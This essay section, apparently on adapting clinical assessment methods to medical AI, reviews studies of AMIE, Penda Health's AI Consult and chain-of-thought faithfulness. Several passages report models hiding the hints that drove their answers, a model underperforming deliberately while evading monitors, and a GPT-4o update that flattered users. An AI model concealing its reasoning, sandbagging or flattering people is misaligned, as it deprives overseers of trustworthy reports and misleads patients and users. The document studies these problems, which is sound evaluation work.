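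The results from 2026 conflict. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro marked 40 practice interviews by junior doctors in Japan. The models gave much lower marks than the two human educators, averaging 3.7 and 4.1 out of 6 against the educators' 5.2. Agreement with the educators' consensus marks, where 1 is perfect, was 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.22 for Gemini.

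Before they discussed the transcripts, however, the two educators' agreement with each other was only 0.14, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models. They also gave high marks without knowing whose interviews they were reading, which suggests that leniency does not come only from reluctance to upset a trainee. Three of the rubric's six scales describe how much supervision the doctor needs, and the educators agreed no better on those (0.13 to 0.17) than on the rest. The study is small, but it should lower expectations of what rewording a scale can do.

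*AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Scores from GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro correlated at 0.90 and 0.87 with the average of five physicians' scores. Using five physicians probably helped, because their average had a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a single physician's scores. This gave the models a steadier standard to match than in Hirosawa's study. But the study used only seven interviews, all about the same case of leg weakness, and a chatbot played the patient.

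Anyone planning to use a language model to mark clinical AI should therefore first have several clinicians mark the same transcripts and check how well they agree. The transcripts should include plenty of serious mistakes, or comparing the model's marks with the clinicians' will not show whether it can spot one. Relying on results from trainees would also be unwise, since a model that marks a medical student's interview well may not mark another model's interview well.

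### AMIE with real patients

The closest thing so far to a mini-CEX for clinical AI is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), conducted at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers recruited patients who had booked urgent care appointments, and 100 of them completed a text chat with the AI, AMIE, up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. The clinic then sent the doctor the transcript and a summary.

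A specialist in internal medicine watched each chat live on the patient's shared screen, with their own camera off. The seven doctors who shared this job had instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to someone, if the chat caused serious distress, if anything AMIE or the patient had written could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never stopped a chat, but they spoke to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had written that a past operation was still to come.

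*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) compares this oversight to the supervision of trainees. The supervisors had a narrower job than mini-CEX assessors, though, because they had to prevent harm but did not have to score the consultation. Three doctors who had not supervised the case rated the transcript later. Using separate raters avoids the conflict between coaching and judging, and three raters are better than one, but they saw only what the patient and AMIE had typed.

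Real patients also raised unexpected problems, which an OSCE script rules out. The researchers withdrew two people mid-chat because they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one on their chart, and the study excluded both problems. One concerned pregnancy and the other mental health. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise such a patient. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

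Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions used the patient's records to settle the final diagnosis. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had listed the right diagnosis for 88, put it in the top three for 73 and ranked it first for 55. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis. The final diagnosis in those cases relied on the judgement of a clinician who may already have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy remained high in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

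The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the doctors who saw the patients. To stop raters from recognising AMIE by its style, they cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and put both plans into the same format. This only partly worked. Raters guessed which was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

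The doctors had more information than AMIE because they could examine the patient, read earlier records and consult AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues think that AMIE kept more possibilities open because it had less information, and so proposed less economical investigations. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam add that the doctors had experience of working in that clinic. A doctor may know, for example, that a scan will take three weeks to arrange and a blood test will give an answer today. Giving AMIE access to records might narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

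AMIE had outscored doctors on most scales in Google's simulations, but it did not do so in the clinic study. The clinic study used a different version of AMIE and different raters, so the results are not strictly comparable. But the most likely reason for the difference is that the doctors in Boston could see patients as they usually do, while those in the simulations had to consult by text.

Halfway through the study, after 50 encounters, AMIE had become slow, so the researchers switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected very little loss of quality, and they may have been right. Still, the headline results combine two systems with about 50 encounters each, which no one would do with the mini-CEX scores of two residents.

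### Halo, feedback and complete records

If a supervisor's general impression affects every rating on the form, a system that writes fluently may score higher on all of them. The doctors who read AMIE's clinic transcripts rated nearly everything favourably, with no more than three of the 98 consultations borderline on any criterion. Patients gave lower ratings than the doctors did on the four criteria that both groups scored, including empathy.

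Raters can judge content separately from prose if the questions are specific enough. Shi's human markers rated GPT-4 very differently for humanistic care and for interviewing, on items such as whether it had asked about past illnesses. The raters in Boston, reading plans in a uniform format, distinguished between a safe plan and a practical one. Evaluators could also test for a halo effect directly by having a clinician rewrite some good answers clumsily and some bad answers elegantly, without changing their medical content. If the marks for clinical judgement changed with the style, the raters would be letting the prose influence them.

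A text chatbot cannot be assessed on physical examination. Residents in Norcini's study got their lowest ratings on this skill, so leaving it out favours the chatbot. Its average over the other domains is therefore not comparable with a trainee's average over all of them. The patient may still need an examination, so an adapted form could at least include an item on whether the chatbot recognises this and tells the patient to see someone who can do one.

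Feedback is harder to adapt. A resident who is told she forgot to check the neck veins will probably check them next week. Norcini and colleagues found that residents improved in every domain over their first year, though feedback was surely only part of the reason. In Boston, the supervisor spoke to the patient after each chat and corrected any errors, but the study had no procedure for teaching AMIE from those corrections. A developer can collect them and revise the system's instructions or retrain the model, which changes every copy at once. But the revision may introduce new faults, so supervisors would need to watch the revised system before relying on their observations of the old one.

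AI is much easier to observe than a trainee. A supervisor sees only a small part of a trainee's work, often chosen by the trainee. With a chatbot, the operator can keep every transcript, and an evaluator can draw a random sample or pull out every consultation that preceded a hospital admission. The evaluator also doesn't have to sit in the room, where an observer's presence can change the consultation. In Boston, the patients knew a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online.

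But someone has to read the transcripts, and the physicians in *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* took about ten minutes over each one. At that rate, a service with 1,000 consultations a day would need roughly 170 hours of reading a day. A language model could do the work far more cheaply, but if it gives credit for mishandled emergencies, having it read more transcripts won't correct the error. A sensible compromise is to have the model flag suspicious transcripts, and to have clinicians read those along with a random sample of the others to see how much the model misses.

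Even complete transcripts do not show whether the patient looked ill or took the advice. The researchers had to wait eight weeks and go through medical records to find out what was wrong with AMIE's patients.

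## Questioning the reasoning behind a decision

A supervisor who watches a consultation can see what a trainee does but often has to guess why. A trainee might send a patient home without a scan because she weighed the risks and decided against it, or because the scan never crossed her mind. In chart-stimulated recall or case-based discussion, the assessor goes over the patient's notes with her and asks for her reasoning.

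An assessor can ask an AI system the same questions, and it will usually give clear, confident answers. Researchers have found ways to check whether those answers are true, including one that would be impossible with a doctor.

### Choosing a case and asking about it

*A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017) dates the method to the early 1980s, when assessors used it to recertify emergency physicians. Medical notes are often too brief to explain why a doctor made a decision. In the interview, the notes remind the doctor of the patient, and the assessor can ask about things that nobody wrote down.

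Who picks the case matters a great deal. In British general practice training, the trainee chooses it and tells the trainer which parts to discuss (Rauf, 2021, *Case-Based Discussion in United Kingdom General Practice Training*). As with portfolios, this lets trainees show their best work. In Australia, Ingham, Fry and colleagues tried adding randomly chosen cases to the direct observation of trainees (2015, *ARCADO*).

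Researchers who use the interview to study doctors have found other ways round the problem, several of which Sinnott and colleagues describe. Some discussed every patient the doctor had seen in half a day. Others picked one case in which the doctor had followed a guideline and one in which they had not. A Canadian team sent an actor to each doctor's practice as a patient, without telling the doctor which patient was the actor, and then used the notes from that visit in the interview.

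The assessor usually starts with an open request, such as "Talk me through this patient", and then asks more specific questions, such as "Why did you order this test?", "What else did you consider?" and "What would have changed your plan?" Some early interviewers used closed questions with multiple-choice answers. These are easier to mark but can give the answer away, because a doctor who is asked "Did you consider a blood clot?" knows that he should have.

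A trained evaluator scores the interview by using the answers and the notes to rate the doctor on a set of items about clinical reasoning. The form has to suit the area of practice, according to *Defining the effect and mediators of two knowledge translation strategies*, a protocol for a rehabilitation study.

Sinnott and colleagues write that research supports the interview's reliability as an assessment. As in other exams, reliability rises with the number of cases and assessors, and *Can case-based discussions in a group setting be used* adds that using several assessors reduces bias from personal relationships. One team in the review by Sinnott and colleagues thought three to five charts were enough to assess a doctor's decision-making. With the error assumed in the earlier example, three charts would give a reliability of 0.43 and five would give 0.56, which may be good enough for feedback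 but not for deciding whether someone can practise. Programmes can also pool evidence from several instruments, as *Composite Reliability of Workplace Based Assessment of International Medical Graduates* (Nair, Moonen – van Loon and colleagues, 2021) did with case-based discussion, the mini-CEX and multisource feedback.

### A missed pulmonary embolism

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with two days of sharp chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in. The triage nurse writes "probably muscular". The doctor notes that she moved house at the weekend and lifted boxes, that her pulse is 104 and her oxygen level 97%, and that her chest X-ray is clear. He diagnoses a strained muscle and sends her home with ibuprofen. Three days later she collapses, and a scan shows blood clots blocking arteries in both lungs, a condition called pulmonary embolism. She had been taking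 a contraceptive pill that contains oestrogen, which raises the risk of clots, but the notes do not mention the pill.

The doctor could have ordered a D-dimer, a blood test that can rule out a clot in a patient at low risk. Under a common checklist called the PERC rule, a doctor should not rule out a clot without further testing if the patient either has a pulse of 100 or more or takes oestrogen.

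Now suppose an AI system had read the same notes and recommended the same plan. An assessor could adapt the interview as follows.

| Question to the doctor | Question to the AI system |
|---|---|
| What did you think was wrong when you first saw her? | Which diagnoses did you consider? (Compare the reply with any reasoning the system wrote before it gave its plan.) |
| Did you ask about contraception, recent travel or earlier clots? | The notes do not mention contraception. Why did you not ask for that information? |
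| What did you make of a pulse of 104, and why no D-dimer? | The same |
| Did the triage nurse's comment influence you? | The same (then remove the comment and rerun the case) |
| What would have changed your plan? | The same (then make that change and rerun the case) |

The doctor might reply that he considered a clot but attributed the fast pulse to pain. In that case he knows the warning signs, and the assessor would want to discuss how much weight he gives them. If he says he never looked at the pulse, he has a different problem. The assessor could not have identified which problem he had by reading the notes alone.

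To predict from this interview how the doctor will treat other patients, the assessor has to believe that the doctor's answers describe his reasoning, that this reasoning led to his decision, and that someone who reasons well about this patient will make sound decisions about new ones.

### Doctors' explanations of their own decisions

The doctor may misremember, because he has seen many patients since. He also now knows about the clot, so he may think he took the possibility more seriously than he did. Sinnott and colleagues list faulty recall among the main pitfalls of the method. The doctor may also slant his answers to protect himself.

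Even an honest doctor with a good memory may not know why he made the decision. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers said which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

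Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a sensible reason for them, much as an onlooker would. In the embolism case, the nurse's comment may have made the doctor less inclined to suspect a clot before he saw the patient. He could sincerely deny this and cite the lifted boxes, because lifting, unlike someone else's guess, is a good reason to suspect a muscular cause.

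The argument has limits. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people give correct explanations when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Choosing stockings is also unlike following a procedure, since a doctor who went through the PERC checklist probably knows that he did.

By questioning a doctor, an assessor can find gaps in his knowledge even if he made up his explanation of the decision afterwards. He cannot explain properly when to use a D-dimer unless he knows, and he will probably still know next week. Because of case specificity, the assessor should not conclude much from this about how he would treat a child with a fever. Questioning is less useful for finding gaps in the knowledge of a language model, which may have passed exams on the subject and can recite the PERC rule on request. With the model, the assessor mostly needs to know whether it used the rule.

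### What drove a model's answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. An explanation can be medically correct and convincing without being faithful. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer. An assessor might hope to treat this text as notes made at the time, which would avoid the problem of memory.

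Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this hope in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young (2026) summarises their design in *Lie to Me*. The researchers inserted hints that pointed to an answer into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The six kinds of hint included the user's own opinion, an answer in the file's metadata, and information that the model should not have had. If a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an assessor should not take detailed working as a sign of candour.

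Young repeated the test on 12 models that developers have released for others to run, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. The search was crude, since text can mention a hint without acknowledging that the model relied on it. The overall rate also depends on how cases are classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Still, an assessor who questions an AI system should obtain its original working if possible, and not rely on the explanation it gives to the user.

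*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which may seem artificial. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the researchers added a line saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations for these answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The models' compliance is not very surprising, because stating the answer outright is close to giving an instruction. But medical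 records are full of other people's opinions, such as a nurse's "probably muscular", and a clinician reading the AI's explanation needs to know whether the AI has merely repeated one.

In another experiment, the same team had each model support every step of its reasoning with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that many of the stated reasons were probably rationalisations. They also report that deletions helped more often than they hurt, but this comparison is misleading because they calculated the "helped" rate only on the 8 to 14 questions that each model had originally got wrong. Across all 100 questions, deletions reduced accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

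The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. If a patient has a swollen calf, a fast pulse and a recent hip operation, a good doctor will suspect a clot and would be right to cite all three facts, even though she would still suspect one if any single fact were missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one item at a time misses such combinations. The same objection applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six mostly small models on 150 questions. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed its answer 21% of the time when the answer had been correct and 40% when it had been wrong. The researchers suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts. It seems at least as likely that correct answers have more evidence behind them, while wrong ones change easily.

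The hint experiments do not have this weakness, because there the answer did change and the explanation left out the cause.

Newer models may make written reasoning less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought is less likely to detect misbehaviour. The model's documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

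These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. The results do not show that Astra would misreport its reasons for a diagnosis. But an assessor cannot assume that a more capable model's working will be a better record of its reasons, and OpenAI writes that auditors need methods beyond reading that working.

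### Predicting what would change the plan

Assessors ask doctors what would have changed their plan because the answer helps show how they would treat other patients. If a doctor says he would have ordered a D-dimer test had the patient been on the pill, the assessor has some idea of how he will treat the next patient who is taking it.

Language models may not be able to answer this question accurately. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict whether a person had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. There were only 1,936 possible combinations, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for each and see exactly where it changed. They then asked the model how a patient would have to differ for it to give the opposite prediction, and checked the answer by giving it the altered patient's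 details in a new conversation.

When the researchers asked the models for any change that would reverse their prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always reversed its prediction, often by choosing the most extreme patient available. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly suggested one that was too small to reverse the prediction. They found the nearest patient who would have got the opposite prediction in only 10% to 19% of heart disease cases.

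A system with this fault might claim that it would have ordered a D-dimer at a pulse of 110, and then not order one at 115. It might still have cited the right reasons for its original decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats giving the right reasons for a decision and predicting how it would change as separate abilities, and warns against combining them in one score.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so greater capability alone may not fix the problem, but training might. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models got considerably better at it, even on prompts from a different source, though the researchers did not test them on medical decisions.

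### Changing one fact and rerunning the case

An assessor who doubts a doctor's explanation cannot present the same patient again with one fact removed, such as a nurse's comment, because the doctor would remember the patient. Researchers can show different versions of a case to different groups of doctors, but the results only show how doctors respond on average. With an AI system, an assessor can restore the original conditions, change one fact, and run the case a hundred times.

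Suppose the system explains that it suspected a muscular cause because the patient had been lifting boxes and her oxygen was normal. The assessor runs the original case and three altered versions. The results in this table are invented.

| Version of the case | Runs in which the system recommended a D-dimer, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 |
| No lifting at the weekend | 15 |
| Oxygen level 91% instead of 97% | 90 |
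| Nurse's comment removed | 68 |

The explanation was right that oxygen mattered. It was probably wrong about the lifting, and it left out the nurse's comment, which had a large effect.

Repeating the runs is necessary because the same system can give different answers to the same case. If p and q are the shares of runs that recommend the test before and after the change, and n is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

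√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

The standard error for the lifting is about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 3 could easily be chance. The nurse's comment made a difference of 56 points, which could not easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error for the lifting would fall to about 1.5 points.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this test to 30 questions from medical licensing exams. They had another language model remove one fact at a time from each question, and collected 50 responses to every version. For each fact, they calculated how far its removal shifted the distribution of answers and how often the tested model's explanations cited it as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. It is 1 if the model cites facts exactly in proportion to their effects, and around zero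 if its citations are unrelated to them.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the margins of error were too wide to rank these models, which are also now old. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked how to manage her condition in the long term. Claude's explanations nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, although these details had little effect on its answers. They never mentioned that she was alert and oriented when she arrived, even though removing that detail changed its answers the most.

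Assessors can only test the facts they think of changing. In the embolism case, someone would have to suspect the nurse's comment before trying to remove it. Karvonen and colleagues instead had an AI agent search for causes by editing prompts and sampling 30 responses to each edit. In one investigation, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed two variables. An investigation cost about $1 to $2. The researchers still expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

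The edits can also mislead. If an assessor lowers the patient's oxygen level but leaves her only mildly breathless, the system may be reacting to the odd combination rather than the oxygen level. Matton and colleagues removed facts instead of altering them, because it is often unclear how much a small change in a clinical measurement should matter. When several facts point the same way, the assessor has to change them together. With ten facts, a computer can easily test all 45 pairs, but there are over a thousand possible combinations.

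A system can pass the test and still be dangerous. If its explanation is that it ignores a fast pulse in young patients, and changing the pulse does not change its decision, the explanation is faithful even though ignoring the pulse is bad practice. A clinician still has to judge whether the reasons are good, as in any case-based discussion.

Medical versions of the test have mostly used multiple-choice questions, where it is obvious whether the answer has changed. A management plan can change in many small ways, and someone has to decide which changes count. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasons with its internal processing.

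Rerunning a case shows which facts affect the decision but not how the model processes them, so it does not fill that gap. Looking inside the model may not help much yet either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them made it better at predicting which edits would change the model's behaviour. But knowing what affects the decision may be enough for a hospital to act on. If nurses' guesses were making the system less likely to order D-dimers, the hospital could remove the guesses from its input and rerun old cases to check that it now caught more clots.

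## Feedback from patients, nurses and colleagues

An assessor who watches a consultation, or asks a doctor about it afterwards, covers only a few cases, while the people around the doctor see far more of his work. A ward nurse knows whether he answers calls at night, and a patient knows whether she went home understanding what her tablets were for. Multisource feedback collects this knowledge through structured questionnaires.

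### The British questionnaires

Doctors in the United Kingdom must regularly show that they are still fit to practise, a process called revalidation. Wessex LMCs' *Colleague and patient questionnaires* (2023), guidance from committees that represent general practitioners (GPs), says doctors should seek feedback from colleagues and patients at least once in each revalidation cycle, which normally lasts five years.

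The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, developed one questionnaire for patients and another for colleagues. Patients fill in theirs straight after a consultation, and its nine core items include politeness, listening, explaining the treatment and honesty. The colleague questionnaire has 18 items, including diagnosis, prescribing, record keeping and working within one's limitations, followed by a question about whether the doctor is fit to practise.

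No single group can answer every question about a doctor's work. Patients know whether the doctor listened but often can't tell whether the diagnosis was right, and other doctors, who can judge the diagnosis, are rarely in the room. Nurses and pharmacists find out whether the doctor's instructions are clear and the doses safe, and a receptionist knows how late the clinics run. *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study* (Campbell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) tested the questionnaires on 1,065 doctors, and up to 28% of the doctors' colleagues answered "don't know" to some items. Managers and administrators did so most often, which suggests that people were not simply guessing.

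Campbell and colleagues estimated that a reliability above 0.70 requires 34 patient questionnaires or 15 colleague questionnaires. By the formula in the first section, the error variance in one patient's answers is about 15 times the variance between doctors, and in one colleague's answers about six times. A reliability of 0.80 would require about 58 patients or 26 colleagues.

One reason for needing so many is that nearly everyone gives high marks. Campbell, Roberts and colleagues, in *Factors associated with variability in the assessment of UK doctors’ professionalism* (2011), report an average patient score of 4.80 out of 5, with a standard deviation between doctors of only 0.12. Marks are similarly high on another British questionnaire, *GPAQ-R*, where about 80% of patients rated their GP "very good" at putting them at ease and 0.3% chose "poor" or "very poor".

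Doctors also nominate the colleagues who rate them. *Psychometric analysis of the Swedish version*, a study of the GMC questionnaires in Sweden, notes the concern that lenient raters may hide poor performance.

Scores also vary with the doctor's background and circumstances. After adjusting for other factors, the 2011 analysis found that doctors who had trained in South Asia got lower scores from patients than those who had trained in the UK. Psychiatrists scored 0.12 points, a full standard deviation, below GPs. Locums, who fill in temporarily, got lower scores from colleagues. Doctors scored higher if more of their patients were white or were seeing their usual doctor. The researchers could not tell how far these gaps reflect prejudice, differences in the work, or real differences in performance.

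Patients and colleagues also tended to give low scores to different doctors. Fourteen doctors had unusually low scores from patients only, 18 from colleagues only, and one from both. The groups may have noticed different faults, or many of the low scores may have been due to chance. Campbell and colleagues recommended using the results for the first two or three years mainly to help doctors improve, and looking at other evidence before acting on a low score.

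### Who could rate a clinical AI

A hospital could put similar questions to the people who deal with an AI system.

| Raters | What they could report |
|---|---|
| Patients | Whether the system understood their problem, and whether they knew what to do next |
| Nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff | Unclear instructions, doses they had to query, unnecessary tests, extra telephone calls |
| Clinicians who receive its advice | Whether the advice was correct, arrived in time and was possible to follow in their clinic |

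Patients are the easiest to ask for feedback, and actors playing patients have already rated AMIE. But the staff who carry out an AI system's plan may notice problems that neither the patient nor the prescriber sees. If a system often recommends a drug that is out of stock, for example, the pharmacist has to phone the clinic each time. This might happen with prescriptions from the Utah pilots.

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers. The interviewees worried about wrong doses, interactions between drugs or with herbal products, and colleagues relying too heavily on the system's advice. Some were talking about tools they expected rather than ones they had used, so the interviews are weak evidence of how well any system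 works, but they can help decide what a questionnaire for these staff should cover.

The hospital could send the questionnaire to a random sample of users instead of letting the developer choose the raters. But it could not reuse the British numbers, which depend on how much British doctors differ from one another. If one recommendation in 20 causes the pharmacist extra work, there is a 46% chance that a random sample of 15 will include no such recommendation.

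### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has moderate concerns, and a red alert if it finds a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

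In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

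*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 officers and 9,691 patients at 16 of Penda's clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

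| Source of evidence | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who read the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan about 1.7 times as high with the tool |
| Clinical officers' opinions | All 36 who answered the survey said the tool improved care; 75% said substantially | No comparable survey |
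| Officers' response to red alerts | By the end, 20% of visits finished with one unresolved, compared with 40% when the tool ran silently | Followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23% |
| Patients' reports | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% without the tool (not significant) | Same median satisfaction, 4 out of 5 |
| Treatment failure | Not a study outcome | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without (not significant) |

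The physicians and the officers agreed that the tool improved care, but the patients' reports showed no clear difference. The trial's result is also hard to interpret. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients whose officers had the tool and only 9% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

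These findings can all be true. Korom's figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If so many visits contain an error and only about 2% end in treatment failure, most errors must do no visible harm within two weeks. Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

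The physicians may have overestimated the benefit too, because they were reading notes, and the tool prompted officers to write longer ones. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but some of that could reflect better recording of questions that officers were already asking. The physicians also agreed poorly on which visits contained errors, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings are still informative when averaged over thousands of visits, because they did not know which officers had the tool, but their rating of any single visit is unreliable.

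One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Stories like this are a good reason to ask clinicians, because the 14-day outcome might not have captured the benefit, and one case among thousands would not change the failure rate. But officers are less likely to hear about patients harmed by bad advice, so their stories cannot show how often the tool helps overall.

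Neither study surveyed the pharmacists and laboratory staff who handled the resulting prescriptions and test orders, but any Penda employee could report a safety problem. Employees filed 12 reports during the first study, five about patients of officers without the tool and seven about patients of officers with it, which is too few to compare the two groups.

### What the raters miss

Patients may be satisfied with bad care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result is plausible, since some patients ask doctors for antibiotics for a cold. A chatbot could similarly please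 people by warmly telling them they are right.

Staff often say nothing about advice they ignore. Officers could rate each of AI Consult's responses thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rated only 12.5% of them. Of those ratings, 94.5% were thumbs up, and even in the first two weeks, when officers were most critical, about 87% were. Yet in the first month, officers who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as officers who couldn't.

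Penda's managers found out why by shadowing officers in the clinics. The system was often too slow, and some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. An officer in that position has no particular reason to click thumbs down, since the advice may be good. Penda made the tool faster and coached officers to write their notes during the visit, and the share of visits with unresolved alerts fell.

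Colleagues who rate a doctor can also draw on months of working together. They have seen how he behaves when he is tired and whether he admits mistakes, so they have some basis for judging whether he is honest. An officer who uses AI Consult all day learns its habits, such as flagging an injection as wrong when the patient is vomiting and cannot keep tablets down. But she has no comparable basis for judging whether it is honest, and an update may make what she has learned out of date. She does not need to spare the tool's feelings, but at Penda she might have worried about offending the managers who were promoting it, even though the survey was anonymous.

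### When ratings become a training signal

A developer can use ratings to train a model as well as to judge it. Training makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. If people like both correct answers and agreement, the model may learn to give more of both. Its ratings then rise, but nobody can tell from the ratings how much of the rise comes from better answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

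On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed.

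OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off about the model's behaviour, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later wrote that this had been the wrong decision. (Penda's first study also used GPT-4o, but had ended a week before the update.)

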